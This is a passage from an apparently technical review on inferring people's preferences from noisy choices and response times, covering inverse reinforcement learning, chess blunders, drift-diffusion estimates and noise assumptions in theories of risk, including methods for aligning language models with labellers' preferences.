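Prominence causes a similar problem. If people often choose an insurance plan, it may be because they like it or because it is at the top of the page. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a term for how often people encounter each option, and notes that in data from a single market this term behaves much like extra utility.

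Engh's remedy uses the arrival of new products. Suppose a new plan halves the overall odds of choosing plan A over plan B, without changing how prominent A and B are relative to each other. If people are pulled only towards their usual choices, the odds should also halve within each group of customers whose circumstances are the same. If only prominence influences them, the odds within each group should not change. A change between these two extremes measures the mix of the two influences. Researchers can check the assumptions by comparing this mix across groups, since it should be the same in each. To then separate prominence from utility, they need something that changes one without the other, such as reordering the page.

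### Every preference fits some pattern of error

When one choice leads to another, a learner must also work out whether a person values an action or what it leads to. Suppose a commuter turns left at a junction to reach a bakery. A learner could give each turn a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the commuter takes it. The logit rule would then reproduce the commuter's behaviour exactly, but the learner would still expect a left turn if the bakery moved. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this trivial reward to show that a perfect fit is weak evidence that the learner has found the right rewards. They also report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant, provided the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

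Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens without that knowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. They also assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so a shortage of data is not the problem.

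Even then, any reward function is possible, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that the learner also cannot act safely on the person's behalf. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

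Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. Consider a driver who takes the motorway on weekdays and the coast road on Sundays. These explanations all fit:

- The driver wants nothing and follows this pattern regardless.
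- The driver wants to follow exactly this pattern, and always does what they most want at that moment.
- The driver wants to avoid exactly this pattern, and always does what they least want.
- The driver wants the opposite of what they really want, and their planner treats every reward function as if it were its opposite.

The first three explanations are called degenerate because they only restate the behaviour. They are also about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for any explanation that fits needs little extra code to become a program for the behaviour. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour, and a few extra lines turn that shortest program into any of the degenerate explanations. The fourth explanation is about as long as the true one because it only adds two minus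 signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the few operations involved are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic account of human error would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. As weaker evidence, they add that nobody has found a simple theory despite centuries of trying.

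Simplicity would not solve the problem even if this further claim were false. The true explanation would then be roughly tied with the degenerate ones, and it is roughly tied with its reverse whether or not the claim holds. Small differences in program length could still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. But which explanation is shorter could depend on the programming language, and we cannot tell from the driver's behaviour which language to use.

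### What each way out assumes

The usual solution is to assume that people are nearly rational. This rules out the driver who always does what they least want, but not the one who wants to do exactly what they do, because that driver is perfectly rational. So the learner also needs to restrict the reward function, for example by letting it depend on where the driver ends up but not on the route.

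A method for learning preferences must also assume how close to rational people are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the researcher sets a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose a driver takes the coast road 40% of the time, although it is better than the other road by 1. The driver loses 0.6d on average if the coast road is better by d, and 0.4d if it is worse by d. With a limit of 0.3, the coast road could be anywhere from 0.75 worse to 0.5 better. This range leaves open which road the driver prefers, and it excludes the true value of 1. Raising the limit to 0.6 includes the true value, but the coast road could then also be up to 1.5 worse.

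Another approach is to learn how people err on tasks where their goals are known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people in small mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Half also chose noisily. A neural network learned how each kind planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The researchers measured what share of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

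| What the learner assumed | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People follow the logit rule | 80% |
| People plan almost perfectly, adjusted to fit their behaviour | 86% |
| People err as they did on tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Nothing about how people plan | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the network could adjust the planner and the rewards together from an arbitrary starting point, it learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted 72% of perfect planners' moves in new mazes, compared with 64% when it started from near-perfect planning.

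Learning people's errors also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. For perfect planners, the network recovered 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning model. But the exact model recovered only 9% when those planners chose noisily.

This approach relies on people making the same kinds of errors on new tasks as on old ones, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The assumption can fail when people have not practised a task. In Ortega and Stocker's puzzle, for example, people made errors because they had not learned the solution.

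The learner must also be right about the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that they wanted to win each game. That assumption is reasonable for professionals, but Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where assuming that a player wants to win would not be. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She would make the same call whether she wanted the money and judged from the cards that she would win, or wanted to flatter Bob by losing and judged from his confidence that he had an even better hand.

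A learner can instead restrict the kinds of planner it considers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a new user of a film service. In one version, the person's average loss per choice falls towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their last choice, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better one option is than another, because the person may hardly ever choose the worse ones. In the other version, the person's estimates of the rewards become accurate, but the person keeps making errors according to the logit rule. The observer can then work out the differences in reward from how often the person picks each option. This method requires knowing the precision, so it assumes away the first confusion.

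A known bias can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect rationality would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their choice does not show which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner can infer the preference from this choice only if it knows the person is an optimist.

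Finally, a learner could rely on what people regard as mistakes. If a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline, nobody concludes that the student wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about goals and errors that do not come from observing behaviour alone. A learner that asks the student still needs such assumptions, because the answer is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that it is honest and well informed.

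People are only moderately good at recognising where others go wrong. Anderson and colleagues asked 720 visitors to chess forums to look at pairs of positions and say in which one the player had made a serious mistake. The visitors were right 69% of the time, while a statistical model that relied mostly on the share of available moves that were bad was right 79%. Judgments about whether a choice was rational at all are less settled. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

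### Telling the limits apart

If a learner assumes that one of the limits described so far causes a person's errors, it can test which one. The table shows what to expect under each limit when one thing changes and the rest stay the same. A harder problem here means one that takes more steps or more information to solve.

| Limit | More time | Harder problem | Larger utility gap | Same question repeated |
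|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Fewer errors | More errors, because evidence builds up more slowly | Errors become rare, apart from lapses | Answers vary, and the better option usually leads |
| Costly thinking | Choices move away from habit | Choices move towards habit | More thought and fewer errors | Answers may vary, but the habitual option can lead |
| Search that stops early | Fewer errors if the search goes further | Errors jump once the best option is out of reach | Little change | The same error every time, unless search depth varies |
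| Options hard to tell apart | Little change after a proper look | Little change, unless the options become harder to compare | Errors become rare | Forced choices vary, and the better option leads slightly |

The learner can change the utility gap between two options without knowing its size, for example by adding £50 to one of them. If the person still doesn't choose that option, they may not have found it, or they may prefer another by more than £50. If they choose it once it is easier to find, with its value unchanged, they didn't choose it earlier because they hadn't found it.

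These tests assume that extra time or a clearer layout does not change what the person wants. They also work less well when several limits apply at once. For instance, a chess player short of time may both search less deeply and rely more on habit.

### Known mistakes in chess endgames

Chess endgames allow a cleaner comparison because both the goal and the correct moves are known. Anderson and colleagues define a blunder as a move that worsens the result a player would get if both sides played perfectly. They collected 24.6 million positions from online games and 880,000 from tournaments between top players, leaving out positions that were already lost. Their main measure of difficulty is b, the share of legal moves that are blunders.

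A simple rule roughly reproduces how often players blunder. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

b / (b + c(1 − b)).

The best-fitting value of c is about 15 for the online games and 100 for the tournaments. When half the legal moves are blunders, the rule gives blunder rates of 6% online and 1% in tournaments. When 90% are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%.

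This is a logit rule in which all sound moves have one utility and all blunders another. The logarithm of c is therefore the precision times the value of avoiding a blunder, or 2.7 online and 4.6 in tournaments. The moves alone can't show whether tournament players are more precise or care more about the result. If both groups care equally, the tournament players' precision is 1.7 times that of the online players. This figure reflects both skill and time to think, because most of the online games were very fast.

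To separate the effects of skill and difficulty, the researchers compared players of different strength in equally difficult positions. Difficulty mattered more than skill, just as it had mattered more than the time available. Online players rated 1800 almost always beat players rated 1200, yet they blundered more often than the weaker players when their positions were harder, with the share of legal moves that were blunders 20 percentage points higher. Extra time reduced blunders by a larger percentage for stronger players.

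Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in three-minute games, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. Measures of difficulty were right 75% of the time, the players' ratings 55% and the time left 53%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions. But when the researchers held difficulty constant by analyzing 25 common positions separately, the player's rating alone was right 62% of the time, the time left 54% and both together 63%. Skill had seemed almost irrelevant because difficulty varied so much between positions. The time left might also matter more in data that included longer games.

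In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In each of the examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain from blundering on purpose. A model that gives stronger players higher precision in every position cannot produce this pattern, but a learner that did not know the goal could easily explain it by inferring that strong players prefer a draw in those positions.

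## What do response times add?

People usually take longer to choose between two options when they value them almost equally. A learner that records how long each choice takes can therefore estimate which option a person prefers and how strongly. Response times can also indicate that the option a person picks most often may not be the one they value most.

### How the less valued option can win most choices

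Suppose the difference in value that a person feels between A and B varies from one occasion to the next. With probability 0.7, A feels better by 1, and with probability 0.3, B feels better by 4. The person picks A 70% of the time, but A's average lead is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

If utility is the average of what the person feels, B has the higher utility.

The logit and probit rules exclude this case by assuming symmetric noise, so A's lead is as likely to feel larger than average by a given amount as smaller by the same amount. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that without an assumption of this kind, we can't tell from choice frequencies which of two options has the higher utility. However often a person picks A, some noise with an average of zero would explain the choices even if B were better. Choices alone can't test the assumption, yet conclusions can depend on it. In a 2000 study,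 Buschena and Zilberman found that their data supported alternatives to expected utility theory if the noise was equally large for every pair of gambles, but that the alternatives did no better than expected utility if its size could vary.

Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure £1 and a 1 in 20 chance of £20, and their appetite for risk varies from day to day. They take the sure £1 60% of the time, even though the gamble feels better by 0.05 on average. This happens because the gamble feels better by 2.31 on their boldest days but worse by only 0.83 on their most cautious days.

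This average depends on how utilities are compared between days. The example gives £1 a utility of 1 every day. If £20 had a utility of 1 every day instead, the sure £1 would have the higher average utility, by about 0.05, even though every choice would be the same. Response times could help decide between the two scales, because preferences are strongest on bold days under the first scale and on cautious days under the second.

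### Quick choices and strong feelings

People choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, and this link is well established. They take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and researchers have found the same pattern in choices between colours, gambles and payments at different dates. People take longest when the choice matters least because they do not know in advance that two options are close, and finding out takes time.

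Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment, whichever option it favours. In the first example, the felt difference is large whenever it favours B, so the person picks B quickly. If a choice takes one second divided by the felt difference, choices of B take a quarter of a second and choices of A take a full second. Half a second into each of 100 trials, the person has picked B in 30 and A in none.

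This suggests a test. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the fractions of A choices and B choices that take no longer than t. The learner can conclude that A's utility is at least as high as B's if

(1 − p) F_B(t) ≤ p F_A(t) for every t.

A must be at least as common as B among the choices made within any given response time, not just among all choices. If the person picks each option half the time, choices of B must be slower than choices of A throughout the range of response times. If they pick A 70% of the time, the fraction of B choices made by any given time can be up to 7/3 times the fraction of A choices made by then.

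The test works because the choices made within a time t are those in which the felt difference exceeded some size s. If the condition holds, then for every s, A leads by more than s at least as often as B does, so A's average lead cannot be negative. The learner does not need to know the form of the noise or exactly how the felt difference affects speed, as long as larger differences lead to faster choices and the relationship is the same for both options.

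In the example, A fails the test because B is ahead after half a second, and B fails because A has won more trials by the end. The learner avoids a mistake but does not discover that the person values B more.

The learner loses nothing by this caution if the usual models are right. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always passes if the noise is symmetric, or if the choices come from a drift-diffusion model with a fixed or falling boundary. But the proofs apply to complete distributions of response times. With a few dozen trials, the learner sees very few of the quickest choices, and the worse option could be ahead early on just by chance.

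### Predicting choices the person has never made

If the learner assumes symmetric noise, the majority choice shows the better option in each pair. Response times then help with pairs the person has never compared. In the earlier example, a person chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time and tea over cocoa 80% of the time. These shares suggest that the person prefers coffee to cocoa, but only if the noise is the same for both pairs.

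Response times can replace that assumption. When comparing tea with coffee, the person feels that coffee is better 40% of the time. Because the lead they feel for tea varies symmetrically around its average, it is also more than twice that average 40% of the time. These large leads produce the quickest tea choices, which make up two thirds of all tea choices (40 out of 60). The time by which the person has made two thirds of their tea choices therefore corresponds to a lead of twice the average.

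For cocoa, the matching time is the one by which the person has made a quarter of their tea choices (20 out of 80). If the coffee time is longer, tea's lead over coffee is smaller than its lead over cocoa, so the person prefers coffee to cocoa. Comparing mean or median times could give the wrong answer.

If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can also use response times to predict how often the person would choose coffee over cocoa, without assuming normal noise as the earlier prediction of 72% did. The learner first finds the time by which half of all tea–coffee trials have ended in tea, which corresponds to tea's average lead over coffee. The predicted probability of choosing coffee over cocoa is the share of all tea–cocoa trials that end in tea within that time.

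### Separating preference from caution

In the drift-diffusion model, response times give a simple estimate of the drift. The average evidence at the moment of choice is v times the mean decision time, as before. It is also a(2p − 1), where p is the share of choices that go to the better option. Therefore

v = a(2p − 1) / mean decision time.

With a boundary of 1, a 73.1% share for the better option and a mean response time of 0.924, the drift is 0.462/0.924 = 0.5, the same value used in the earlier examples.

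This estimate requires knowing the boundary, which the learner can also infer. All three travellers in the table choose cheese 73% of the time, so the learner cannot tell from their choices alone whether a traveller has a strong preference and little caution or a weak preference and a lot of caution.

| Drift towards cheese | Boundary | Cheese chosen | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
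| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

The log-odds of the choices equal 2av, where v is the drift and a is the boundary, so a share p of 73.1% gives av = 0.5. Dividing 2p − 1 by the mean time gives v/a, which is 0.5 for the traveller in the middle row. Multiplying the two gives v² = 0.25, so v = 0.5 and a = 1.

Response times still do not separate the strength of a person's preference from the speed at which they extract evidence about it. The drift is the utility difference multiplied by that speed, so someone who cares a lot about which sandwich they get can have the same drift as someone who cares less but judges sandwiches quickly.

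Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, extend this idea to lists of different comparisons, each made once. They code a choice as z = 1 for the first option and z = −1 for the second, and write t for the time it took. The learner predicts a number g for each comparison from the features of the options, and looks for the predictions that minimise the average of

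t·g²/2 − z·g.

Over many choices between similar options, this average is smallest when g equals the mean of z divided by the mean of t. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio is v/a. If the drift is a weighted sum of features, finding the weights is about as easy as fitting a straight line.

They tested the method on existing data from 100 people, who chose between a sum of money now and $10 later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted about 40 others. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without, a difference of about half a choice per person. A race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately, had an error rate of 12.2%. Including response times also raised the estimated patience of nearly 90% of people, though their true patience is unknown.

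The model fit the response times less well than it seems. About 95% of them fell within one standard deviation of its prediction, but in a drift-diffusion model at least a sixth should fall outside that range. The model therefore seems to overestimate how much people's response times vary.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a similar ratio but first estimates how long each comparison should take. It then fits the utilities with a loss function designed so that small errors in those estimates do not bias the result.

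### Learning from people who disagree

The ratio can mislead when choices come from different people. Suppose 70% of people have a drift of 0.5 towards A, the other 30% have a drift of 1.5 towards B, and everyone has a boundary of 1. The average drift is 0.1 towards B, but people choose A 53% of the time. Dividing by the mean time still gives a drift of 0.06 towards A. The ratio in effect weights each person's drift by the time they take, so people with strong preferences get less weight because they decide quickly.

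Developers who train language models on people's choices face this problem, because they often pool answers from anonymous labellers who may each contribute very few. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve it by giving quick choices more weight. With a boundary of 1, a choice made at time 0.25 has a weight of 3, one at time 0.5 a weight of 1, one at time 1 a weight of 0.16, and one at time 2 almost none. The learner counts choices of A as positive and choices of B as negative, and takes the weighted average. Echenique and colleagues prove that this average approaches the true average drift whatever the mix of preferences, and that no other smooth weighting does.

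The learner can estimate the boundary from the quickest choices. Evidence rarely moves far in a very short time, however strong the preference, so the number of very quick choices indicates how far away the boundary is. This works only if everyone has the same boundary, because otherwise the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group.

In simulations, the new method's error kept shrinking as the number of choices grew, while a logit model's error levelled off even when the researchers gave the model the correct boundary.

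They also pooled 13,793 choices by 98 of the people who chose between money now and $10 later, and tried to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The similarity between the estimated and target weights, where 1 means identical proportions, was 0.998 with response times and about 0.993 without them. Drawn as arrows, the two sets of weights would be about 4 degrees apart with response times and 6 or 7 without them.

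The target itself came from choices alone. The researchers fitted a logit model to each person's choices and averaged the results. A logit model measures preference multiplied by caution, so if some people were more cautious than others, the target gave them too much influence.

### Ranking times instead of measuring them

A learner can also use response times without a model of how people decide. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that one person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts each person's comparisons by speed and looks for utilities that differ more between the two options when the choice was faster. It never compares one person's times with another's, so it does not matter if some people are slower at everything.

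The method fits the utilities by treating each ranking as a series of logit choices. It picks the comparison with the strongest preference, then the strongest of those left, and so on. Each comparison's predicted utility gap is used where the logit rule would normally use an option's utility. A dummy comparison with a gap of zero is always ranked last, which pushes the predicted gaps to favour the options people chose. If a ranking has only one real comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary logit rule.

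With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a choice-only model to perform equally well. Shuffling the times made it clearly worse, so the benefit came from the information in them. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a method that assumed a fixed formula linking response time to preference strength. When simulated groups differed in speed, that method did worse than one that ignored the times.

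Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers written by language models. The times did not help, even when the researchers ranked them within each worker and grouped texts of similar length. The recorded times probably included much more than choosing, because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers in several categories and justify their choices.

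Agreement between workers worked better than response times. Four workers had judged each comparison, and ranking comparisons by how much the four agreed raised accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Using the workers' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

### Adapting to a new person

A language assistant may have only a few choices from a new user. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a neural network to predict a person's next choice from a handful of earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version cannot adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The limit comes from the network, because a logit model fitted separately to the same choices would recover the person's preferences.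 Dividing average choices by average response times gives the network a signal proportional to the utility difference, which it can use directly.

In simulations, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small early language model, on people whose preferences differed from any in its training data. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88%. On people like those in the training data, adding response times lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5%.

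In the human test, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, and each person would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers held back some participants to serve as new people. The table shows how often GPT-2 predicted their choices correctly.

| Example choices from the new people | Without response times | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 61% |
| 8 | 63% | 67% |
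| 16 | 63% | 71% |

The gain of 7 percentage points with 16 examples is much smaller than the 18 points in the simulations, where every response time came from the drift-diffusion process that the method assumes.

### What else takes time

Recorded times include reading, interruptions and other delays, which affect the methods differently. The table again uses a person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, and a learner who knows the boundary. The ratio is the estimate based on mean response time, and the weighted average is the method designed for groups.

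| Delay | Drift estimated from the ratio | Drift estimated from the weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reading adds 1 to every time | 0.24 | Below 0.08 |
| An interruption adds 10 to one time in 20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The weighted average depends heavily on quick choices, so a reading delay makes it nearly useless, while an occasional long pause has little effect. Echenique and colleagues therefore provide a version that estimates the reading time and subtracts it, but this requires the delay to be the same for every choice. Very quick accidental clicks would make the boundary look lower than it is.

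For longer texts, one suggestion is to add a feature that affects the model's drift. In a linear model, however, such a feature pushes the drift towards one of the two answers, whereas text that is hard to compare should bring the drift closer to zero, whether it is positive or negative.

Ranking is less sensitive to delays. A constant reading time leaves the order unchanged, and an interruption only moves one comparison to the bottom of its list. The test proposed by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also remains valid when delays are unrelated to which option the person picks, because such delays slow choices of A and B alike. The loss function in *Preference Learning with Response Time* is robust to small errors in estimating the expected time, but not to times that measure something other than deciding.

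Habit is a more serious problem because it makes people faster without making their preferences stronger. With a boundary of 0.5, the traveller who prefers cheese but buys ham out of habit chooses ham 71% of the time, with a mean response time of 0.17. A learner that knew the boundary would infer a drift towards ham of 0.9 from the choices alone and 1.2 using the ratio, so the response times make the mistake worse. Ham would also pass Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test, because it is ahead at every moment.

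Echenique and colleagues show that the ratio still works if the starting point varies from choice to choice and averages zero. A lasting habit does not average out, but the learner can detect it by varying the time limit. With a boundary of 2, the same traveller's evidence averages 1.33 at the moment of choice, after a mean time of 3.26. With a boundary of 0.5, it averages −0.21 after a mean time of 0.17. Dividing the 1.54 rise in evidence by the extra 3.09 units of time gives the correct drift of 0.5 towards cheese.

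People also make some choices slowly or quickly for reasons unrelated to how much is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that people can choose quickly when one option is obviously better, even if it is only slightly better. Ranking the child's choices by speed would therefore give the bell on the bicycle more importance than the choice between a bicycle and a pony. Kaufmann and colleagues address this by ranking only comparisons of similar difficulty, which requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on response time.

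## When does a better fit to choices give a worse estimate of preferences?

Researchers usually compare error models by how well they predict choices, ideally ones not used to fit the models. This makes sense for forecasting, but a model can perfectly predict how often a person picks each option and still be wrong about what they want, because a mistake about precision can cancel out a mistake about utility.

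### A perfect fit with the wrong preferences

Suppose a person chooses many times within each of two pairs of phone plans. In the easy pair, the better plan is worth 1 more to them and the plans are simple to compare, so the person chooses with a precision of 2. In the hard pair, the better plan is worth 2 more, but some of its charges are lower and others are higher than the other plan's, so the precision is only 0.5. Under the logit rule, the person picks the better plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 1)), or 88%, in the easy pair and 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or 73%, in the hard pair.

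One learner assumes the same precision for both pairs but allows any utility gap in each. It can match both percentages exactly, with a precision of 1 and gaps of 2 and 1. It therefore estimates that the easy pair matters twice as much to the person as the hard pair, when it actually matters half as much.

Another learner is given what each plan would cost this person and assumes that utility is proportional to money saved, so it sets the hard pair's utility gap at twice the easy pair's. If it also assumes a single precision, its best-fitting predictions are 69% for the easy pair and 83% for the hard one. It has the right ratio of utility gaps but wrongly predicts more mistakes on the easy pair. After 100 choices, split evenly between the pairs, the evidence would typically favour the first learner's model by about 800 to 1.

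The second learner can restore the exact fit by letting precision differ between the pairs, but this would work for any other ratio too, as the last row of the table shows.

| Model | Easy pair | Hard pair | Hard pair's gap ÷ easy pair's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's actual choices | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| One precision, any gaps | 88% | 73% | 0.5 |
| One precision, gaps fixed at 1 to 2 | 69% | 83% | 2 |
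| Two precisions, gaps fixed at 1 to 2 | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| Two precisions, gaps fixed at 5 to 1 | 88% | 73% | 0.2 |

Three of the four models fit the choices perfectly, but their estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of ten. One estimate is correct because of the model's assumption about money, which cannot be tested with these choices. Holding back some of the choices would not help identify the correct model, because all three would predict those equally well. The first learner's error model differs from how the person really chooses, a mistake statisticians call misspecification.

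### Noise and theories of risk

Economists face the same problem when they use choices between gambles to test theories of risk. Suppose that four times in five, a person chooses a certain £30 over an 80% chance of £45. Now divide both chances by four, giving a choice between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £45. Under expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, the difference in expected utility between the options also falls to a quarter of its size. With constant precision, the log-odds of choosing the £30 option fall from 1.39 to 0.35, so the person should choose it 59% of the time.

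If they still choose it 80% of the time, a learner that assumes constant precision has to reject expected utility theory. The learner can keep the theory if it instead lets precision vary and assumes that the second pair is four times as easy to compare, perhaps because its two gambles are so alike.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman as an example of this problem, but that study should carry less weight than it usually gets. In an erratum titled *Generalized expected utility, heteroscedastic error, and path dependence in risky choice*, Buschena and Zilberman (2008) reported that a programming error had produced wrong numbers, some of which affected the interpretation of the results.

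Standard noise assumptions can also put people in the wrong order of risk aversion. Wilcox, in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, points out that in the usual models, a higher risk-aversion parameter does not imply a greater tendency to choose the safer option. To see why, suppose that the utility of £m is

u(m) = m^(1−r) / (1 − r),

or ln m when r is 1. Here r measures risk aversion, and someone with an r of 0 cares only about the average payment. The person can have £40 for certain or toss a coin for £100 or £1, and their precision is 1.

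| Risk aversion r | Utility of coin toss minus utility of £40 | Chance of choosing the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | −1.65 | 16% |
| 1 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.48 | 38% |

As r rises, the utility curve flattens and the gaps in utility between options shrink, while the noise stays the same size. The model therefore predicts that very risk-averse people will gamble more than moderately risk-averse ones. So a person who takes the coin toss 20% of the time could have an r of either 1 or about 0.43. With the two most common families of utility function, this reversal occurs at high enough risk aversion for any two gambles where the better choice depends on a person's risk aversion.

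Wilcox's remedy, called contextual utility, divides the gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. With a precision of 5 on this new scale, the four people in the table choose the coin toss 63%, 39%, 18% and 8% of the time, which is the right order. Letting a person's risk aversion vary from day to day also puts people in the right order, but it tends to produce lopsided noise, and then the more popular option can have the lower average utility.

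Noise can be mistaken for a preference in ordinary shopping too. Someone who nearly always picks the same yoghurt for today, but picks it less reliably for next week, may seem to want variety later. *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* describes a brand-choice experiment in which choices for the future seemed noisier. Adding a taste for variety to the model explained nothing more.

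### Risk aversion that comes from difficulty

A learner has a better basis for its noise assumptions if it can measure difficulty separately. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) generated 2,220 problems and paid people a fixed bonus for correctly identifying the gamble with the highest expected value. Each problem had a right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes without knowing anyone's tastes. They then built an index that predicts the error rate from features of the gambles.

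The most important feature is excess dissimilarity, which is the average absolute difference between two gambles' outcomes, matched from best to worst, minus the difference in their expected values. It is $1.40 for an 80% chance of $20 against a 70% chance of $21. Replacing the second gamble with a 21% chance of $70 leaves the expected values unchanged but raises excess dissimilarity to $21, because each gamble now has a large advantage over the other. The moderate utility model's distance between options captures a similar idea.

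Enke and Shubatt applied the index to almost a million ordinary choices in about 11,000 problems, most of them collected by Peterson and colleagues for a 2021 study. The share of people choosing the option with the higher expected value was 39 percentage points lower in the most complex problems than in the simplest.

Like time pressure, such noise moves choices towards an even split and can be mistaken for an attitude to risk. It makes people seem to avoid risk when the gamble is worth more than the sure payment, and to seek it when the gamble is worth less.

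Enke and Shubatt found this pattern in 2,678 problems that offered a sure payment and had no losses. They assumed that the utility of x dollars is x raised to the power α, so an α below 1 means risk aversion. They estimated an α of 0.77 from problems where the gamble had the higher expected value and 1.04 from problems where the sure payment did. A coin toss for $100 is worth about $41 to a person with the first α and about $51 to a person with the second. If α measured only taste for risk, it should not depend so much on which problems the researcher chose. Most experiments use gambles whose expected value is at least as high as the sure payment, so Enke and Shubatt suspect that published estimates overstate risk aversion for small stakes.

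They also compared how much of the variation in choice rates different models explain.

| What people are assumed to maximise | Same precision for every problem | Precision depends on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 46% | 60% |
| Value according to prospect theory | 58% | 69% |

Expected value with varying precision fits slightly better than prospect theory with constant precision, even though it includes no attitudes to gains, losses or probabilities. A researcher who looked only at the middle column would not see this and would conclude that such attitudes explain much of what expected value misses. The best model uses both these attitudes and varying precision, so difficulty does not explain everything, and Enke and Shubatt do not deny that real risk aversion exists.

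Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes a person's own preferences hard to work out. Some evidence supports this, since people said they were less certain about their ordinary choices when the index was higher, with a correlation of 0.49. Enke and Shubatt also treat any misweighting of probabilities as a mistake. Someone who insists that a small chance of a fortune really is worth more to them than its expected value would disagree, and the choice data can't show who is right.

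Complexity may also change how people choose, which a model that only adds noise would not capture. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) reanalysed an experiment that varied the number of outcomes in each lottery. For most subjects, a model in which people draw on a set of simple rules predicted new choices better than models in which they calculate an expectation and dislike complexity.

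### Predicting choices without modelling preferences

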